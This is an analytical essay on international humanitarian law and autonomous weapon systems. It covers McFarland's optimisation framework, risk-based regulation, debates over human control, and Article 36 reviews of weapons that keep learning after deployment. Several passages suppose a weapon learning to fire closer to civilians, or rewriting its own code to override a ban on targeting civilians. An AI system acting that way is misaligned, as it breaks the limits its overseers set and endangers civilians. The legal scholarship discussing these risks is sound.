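In *Autonomous weapon systems and IHL compliance*, his last paper on the subject, McFarland tries to bring together the arguments for and against AWS. The *Journal of Military Studies* published the paper in March 2024, but the University of Queensland lists it under 2023, the date of its volume. McFarland complains that people argue one point at a time. One writer says that machines react faster and so could spare civilians, and another says that they cannot recognise surrender. The people who bear the legal duties have to collect these arguments and work out for themselves whether and when they may use a particular capability.

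McFarland suggests treating the decision as a constrained optimisation problem. In mathematics, this means finding the best value of a quantity within fixed limits, such as the cheapest airline timetable that still gives pilots enough rest. An armed force introducing an autonomous capability would look for the best balance between the fundamental principles of IHL while satisfying normative, technological and strategic or operational constraints. For the drone on the road, a ban on firing near a hospital would be a normative constraint, the quality of its cameras a technological one, and the need to work under jamming an operational one.

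McFarland's framework helps sort arguments, but it can't produce an answer, because solving an optimisation problem requires scoring the possible solutions and there is no agreed unit for the balance between the principles of IHL. McFarland calls it a "high-level description of a conceptual framework", which is about right. It is still a useful check on one-sided arguments, such as one that shows a weapon's sensors are excellent but addresses no other constraint. It also makes clear that no amount of military benefit makes up for breaking a legal constraint.

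### Looking for the thresholds

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite McFarland's 2022 article among works that treat the regulation of these weapons as risk management. They point out that there is no shared framework for assessing the risks, and adapt one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They use it to assess the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what people have done in response. For autonomous weapons, the responses include remote deactivation, time limits and software that confines the weapon to an area.

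They then rate each risk as negligible, low, high or extreme, using a grid of five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. They also adjust the rating for the quality of the evidence, so a low estimated chance of hitting the wrong target might get the same rating as a more likely danger if the estimate rests on weak knowledge. This improves on McFarland's version, because evidence about a new weapon will often be weak.

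Blanchard and colleagues present their sample grid of ratings as preliminary. On it, "serious" harm with a likelihood of up to 20 per cent counts as negligible, which few IHL lawyers would accept if the harm were the death of the refugees on the road. To find out how much risk the international community would tolerate, they add a second step, which uses a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The formula multiplies how badly a weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, by that principle's abstract importance, and divides the result by the same product for the competing interest, such as national security. A high result means that the principle should prevail.

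They decline to put numbers into the formula because there is no consensus on them and any choice could look arbitrary. They want a forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others to settle the thresholds, but admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant global community. This gives them a procedure for deciding what "unacceptable" means, but it does not close McFarland's gap. Their formula also weighs the principles of IHL against military interests, whereas McFarland requires any solution to stay within the rules.

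### Is McFarland's view permissive?

Elliot Winter, an international lawyer at Newcastle University, calls McFarland's view "more permissive" in the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* and places it outside prevailing scholarly and diplomatic opinion. Winter believes the safest course is to keep an autonomous weapon system under an operator's direct control at all times, partly because AI systems can reproduce racial and gender biases in their training data.

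Winter relies on two quotations from McFarland. In the first, McFarland finds no rule of IHL that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines". This is a modest claim about existing law, and in the policy brief McFarland goes on to say what the law does require. In the second, which Winter quotes with an ellipsis, McFarland says that AWS may greatly reduce the need for direct human intervention. The matching sentence in the brief says that AWS "may greatly reduce the need for, or the possibility of, direct human intervention". McFarland presents this as a complication, and losing the possibility of intervention creates the risk of runaway failure he describes.

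The label is still partly fair. McFarland would allow some attacks that nobody could stop, and he wants new law to interfere as little as necessary. But he does not advocate for autonomous weapons in general. The editors introduced *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum* (2021), his piece on the law on going to war, as showing how these weapons could do more harm than good for international peace.

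Diplomats are also less opposed to McFarland's view than Winter suggests. In the April 2026 text that Winter quotes as the best expression of the international trend, the GGE chair calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair asks States to keep AWS under a responsible chain of command, ensure that people can adequately anticipate and control the effects, prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, confine it to a defined perimeter, and ensure that it can be deactivated in time. Most of these are limits that people set in advance. Winter concedes that the list omits the further power to intervene that he wants. McFarland quotes an earlier chair, who wrote in 2021 that effective human control need not mean direct, manual control.

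McFarland is further from the majority on whether new law is needed. His papers mostly explain what existing law requires, while around 100 countries want a binding instrument. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva pledged only to hold further talks aimed at developing new rules within two years. Opposition from big arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel left it open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). If the negotiators start from the April text, deactivation will be a difficult point, because they will have to decide whether a drone that has lost its link can meet the requirement by switching itself off or whether a person must still be able to switch it off.

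## Legal reviews of weapons that learn after deployment

An operator who cannot watch or stop a weapon during an attack depends on what the State found out about it beforehand. A weapon review should provide that knowledge, but it can do so only if the weapon still behaves in the field as it did when the lawyers examined it. In *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), McFarland and Zena Assaad, who also wrote with Walker-Munro on liability in human-machine teaming, ask how a State can review a weapon whose software keeps learning during use.

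### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each State party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from the moment the State begins to study the weapon until it adopts it. Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that applies to their State, so a surveillance system might raise questions of privacy under human rights law as well as IHL. They may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions. A State that buys a weapon must do its own review, whatever the seller or another government concluded. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a State may give the job to a standing committee or a single official.

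Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, writes that the Protocol has over 170 parties, but cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel review weapons but are not parties, so on that estimate at most about one party in ten is known to comply. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher.

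It is doubtful that customary law binds the remaining States to do the same. The United States treats reviews as a matter of policy and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects custom. Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory. McFarland and Assaad also think the duty has not become customary, relying on earlier work by Jevglevskaja. Buchan finds a narrower duty in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires States to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. A State can hardly do that if it fields a weapon without checking it. But this duty would apply only immediately before the weapon enters service, and would cover only IHL.

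### Software that changes after the review

Developers can train a weapon's software before deployment and then leave it fixed, or they can let it keep adjusting itself in the field, which is called in situ learning. McFarland and Assaad identify three difficulties that in situ learning creates for reviewers. The most obvious is predicting how a complex AWS will behave in combat. This is already hard when the system's responses are fixed, and if the software can alter those responses with little human input, the number of possible sequences of action and reaction grows.

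Reviewers must also consider the rules on targeting, which a weapon review normally leaves out. Lawyers reviewing a rifle do not ask whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer, because the person holding it does that. An AWS may do some of this itself, so its reviewers need a standard for how well it must perform. The standards for people already vary. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used "reasonable belief", at least two States' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty", and a handbook on such rules calls for identification by sight or by certain technical means. It is unclear whether any of these makes sense for a machine, or whether a machine should have to do better than a person. A weapon that learns must also keep meeting the standard as the weapon changes.

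Opaque algorithms add to both problems. A reviewer needs to understand why the software makes its decisions, but some of the most capable algorithms are so complex that even their creators cannot explain particular decisions. Buchan argues that without a technical explanation, even an excellent test record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement".

### Before deployment or after?

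On a plain reading, Article 36 requires reviewers to complete their review before deployment. They would have to anticipate everything that might cause the weapon to change its behaviour, predict each change, and satisfy themselves that all the resulting behaviour was lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

If a scene has 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are about a million possible scenes. Software that learns may respond differently depending on which scenes it has met before and in what order, so ten scenes in a row give about 10⁶⁰ possible histories. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. No test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible histories, and a clever enemy will look for the ones it missed. McFarland and Assaad add that reviewers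 may not even be able to confidently estimate the chance that the weapon will stay within the law over the long term.

Many writers therefore want legal reviews to continue after deployment. Vestner and Rossi, whom McFarland and Assaad quote as representative, propose that the State certify a weapon for a limited set of scenarios and accept that its testing was incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon in use and report to regulators, who could reassess it. The text of Article 36 gives this some support because it covers "new" weapons, and the States known to conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if a modification changes its behaviour in a way that may matter legally. McFarland and Assaad see no problem in extending this to changes that a system makes to itself.

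Article 36 is meant to prevent harm. If a weapon learns something on Monday and lawyers review it on Friday, it may already have fought for days in a way that nobody had reviewed. McFarland and Assaad accept reviews after deployment only if each review still assesses the weapon's future use.

### A condition for repeated reviews

They require each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn to do before the next review. Let Bₙ be the weapon's behaviour at review n, Lₙ the further behaviour it could plausibly learn before review n + 1, and Rₙ the behaviour that reviewers have assessed and found lawful. The condition is then:

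Bₙ ∪ Lₙ ⊆ Rₙ

The notation is not McFarland and Assaad's. A State can meet the condition by reviewing the weapon more often, which leaves Lₙ less time to grow, or by restricting what the software can learn. McFarland and Assaad expect that restrictions will probably be necessary, and argue that a weapon's review schedule should depend on how much it can learn.

The condition is less strict than it looks in the formula, because McFarland and Assaad ask reviewers to be "sufficiently certain" that the weapon is unlikely to go beyond what they assessed. This is a judgement about risk, like McFarland's test for human intervention. Each set has to consist of actions in particular circumstances, since firing at a vehicle with a gun in it may be lawful in a closed military zone but unlawful among armed farmers. A commander who moves a weapon can therefore put its actions outside Rₙ, even if the weapon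 has learned nothing.

### Locate and shoot

McFarland and Assaad give the example of an autonomous weapon system that locates and shoots targets. If it learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, by an amount that depends on distance and speed, it needs no new review because it is doing the same task better. It might instead learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed, because it destroys more targets that way. That would increase the risk to civilians, so a person would have to consider whether the State is still taking all feasible precautions.

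McFarland and Assaad describe harmless learning as optimisation, and distinguish it from the acquisition of new behaviour. In the ordinary sense of the word, however, both changes are optimisation, since both make the weapon better at destroying its targets. McFarland and Assaad separate the two by adding that an improvement must not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. Somebody then has to assess whether the risk has increased before deciding whether to hold a review, even though making that assessment is much of the purpose of a review.

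Even learning to lead a target may add some risk to others. On a busy road, shots that miss will tend to land further forward, perhaps on the next vehicle. The extra danger may be trivial, but a reviewer would have to know about the change to judge that.

### Can reviewers limit what they cannot predict?

McFarland and Assaad argue that nobody can predict everything a weapon will learn, yet their condition requires reviewers to know what it could learn before the next review. The two are compatible because engineers can limit a weapon's behavior without predicting everything it will learn. For example, separate software that does not learn can block any shot outside a set area or after a set time. McFarland and Assaad quote a 2018 US Defense Department document that recommends roughly this design for the most demanding systems, to hold them to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors".

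This works for limits that a machine can measure directly, but less well for the rule against firing near civilians in the locate-and-shoot example, because that rule depends on how well the weapon recognises civilians. If the recognition software stays fixed, testers can measure how often it misses people, and reviewers can decide whether that is acceptable in a given place. If that software also learns, the limit itself changes along with the behaviour it is meant to restrict.

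The weapons lawyer William Boothby, whom McFarland and Assaad cite, would let a weapon learn to detect civilians more reliably but not to loosen its own restrictions. These two kinds of learning can be hard to tell apart in practice. A neural network that gets better at recognising people in one setting can get worse at it in another, and nobody would know without testing it again.

The condition therefore seems workable for weapons that learn within fixed and measurable limits, and probably for few others. For other weapons it comes close to a ban on in situ learning, although McFarland and Assaad do not describe it that way. An armed force could still collect data in combat, retrain the software at a base and review the new version before deploying it. Lₙ would then be empty, but the force would lose the speed that makes in situ learning attractive.

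### Reviewing weapons in the middle of a war

McFarland and Assaad concede that their scheme would be difficult to carry out. Reviewers may not get access to a weapon during combat, and the necessary experts and resources may not be available in the field. Each weapon may also learn from its own experience, so an army that sent out 500 identical drones could soon have 500 different ones and would in principle have to review each of them. Pooling the data and giving all the drones the same update would solve this problem, but it requires reliable communications, and armed forces often want autonomy because they expect to lose communications.

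Some researchers were working on weapons that report their own changes, to indicate when a new review might be due. McFarland and Assaad regard this as only part of a solution. A reporting tool would have to identify which changes matter legally, and a weapon that has started to mistake civilians for soldiers may detect nothing unusual. They also doubt whether review procedures developed now will suit later systems. They are somewhat encouraged that governments are increasingly willing to share information about their reviews. Several of McFarland's colleagues were helping to organise this sharing.

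### The group's other work on reviews

The University of Queensland's publication list does not name McFarland as an author of the group's other articles and reports on weapon reviews. Sanders and Copeland wrote much of this work. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), they described reviews as critical for keeping inherently unlawful autonomous weapons out of use, and for restricting others where they cannot comply with international humanitarian law predictably and reliably. They also acknowledged that the mechanism was weak because few States conducted reviews and there were no standard methods.

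With Liivoja, they returned to the subject in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022). Buchan concludes from the article that reviewers can do more than pass or fail a weapon. They may, for example, recommend against firing a mortar at targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. Buchan also cites the article in arguing that software that only helps people choose targets may need a review as a means of warfare, and counts Liivoja and colleagues among those who want reviews throughout a weapon's life, a position close to McFarland and Assaad's.

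In 2021, Massingham and McKenzie considered how reviews could serve as evidence after something has gone wrong. The Statute of the International Criminal Court does not make recklessness a crime. In general, prosecutors must show that the accused intended the prohibited result or knew that it was virtually certain. Massingham and McKenzie imagine a machine that rewrites its own code to override a ban on targeting civilians. Its operator may not have known this, so a conviction would be very difficult. They want reviews of autonomous weapon systems to cover the training data, the weapon's predictability and any sign of self-learning, and they want armed forces to document how they distribute this information.

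However, a record from before deployment shows only what the operator knew about an earlier version of a learning weapon. Repeated reviews would help, because a commander who had read that the weapon now fired closer to civilians could no longer claim not to have known about the change.

In 2023 Rosie Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja published a report on what States had told the GGE about reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski summarised it in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, West Point. The three had read all the written submissions by States from 2013 to 2023, as well as some by bodies such as the ICRC, and found that participants' positions had developed little. They grouped the material under six themes, including transparency, the independence of reviewers and the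 modifications that require a new review, and derived 18 points for discussion.

The Australian Defence Force used those points at an expert meeting in Sydney in March 2023, where officials, academics and people from industry expanded them into 30 "elements of possible good practice". The participants did not settle which modifications of an AWS require another review, which Sanders and Cavdarski list among the key challenges from the meeting. Buchan quotes a passage of the meeting report in which some participants wanted users and their legal advisers to understand the conditions for which reviewers had approved a weapon, to help them tell whether they needed a new review or only ordinary legal advice about an operation.

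*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second Sydney meeting, which Copeland chaired in April 2024. Experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States compared national practices and discussed matters such as the security of AWS and the role of industry. The report calls legal reviews "far from universal" and describes the participants as a community of like-minded States. These eight governments may well agree on good practice without persuading others to start reviewing weapons. Australia did take the work to a wider audience through a working paper on the Sydney meetings, which UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists among the GGE's documents for August 2024.

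### Which changes need a new review?

On the question that the 2023 meeting left open, Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new, and needs another review, when it undergoes a material change. Modifying software that defends a State's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. On this view, Article 36 does not require continuous review throughout a weapon's life.

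Buchan's disagreement with McFarland and Assaad is smaller than it sounds, because they too require no new review for changes that do not increase legal risk. Buchan also recognises that learning systems may develop unlawful behaviour, and says reviewers may have to confine AI-enabled systems to defence or stable surroundings, insist on direct human control, or refuse approval. But both of Buchan's examples are changes that people make deliberately and so know about. A weapon that alters itself may change materially without anyone noticing, and Buchan does not explain who would check for this. McFarland and Assaad's schedule at least sets a date for a check. Australia has also chosen the wider approach. Its 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends reviews of AWS across the whole life cycle, including service in the field.

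*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (McKee and Colclough, 2025) is about changes that soldiers may need within hours. In a scenario from a May 2025 symposium, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks, and the software needs an update. Under Army rules, a substantial change to a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough, both US Army officers working in law, call this arrangement a single point of failure. They suggest letting legal advisers in combat units conduct preliminary reviews, letting regional commands review modifications to a system that headquarters has already approved, or creating a board to fast-track urgent cases.

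Because people change the software in this case, a review can still come before use if the lawyers are quick enough. The proposal for regional commands fits McFarland and Assaad's condition quite well. Headquarters would decide the lawful range of behaviour, and lawyers nearer the front would check whether an update stayed within it.

McKee and Colclough leave open when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a fresh review. McFarland and Assaad's test suggests that the old review still covers the new software if it recognises a tank under tyres and makes no more mistakes than before. But if the software does so by accepting vaguer shapes as tanks, it may also fire at a farm lorry loaded with tyres, and lawyers would need to review it again.

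Buchan would probably object to leaving that check to lawyers in the field, who may lack both the technical knowledge to review AI and expertise in the other areas of international law that a review must cover, and may have no experts at hand to consult. A unit's legal adviser could compare two error rates, but someone would first have to test the new software on enough tanks and farm lorries to produce them, and a unit in combat probably could not do that in a few hours.
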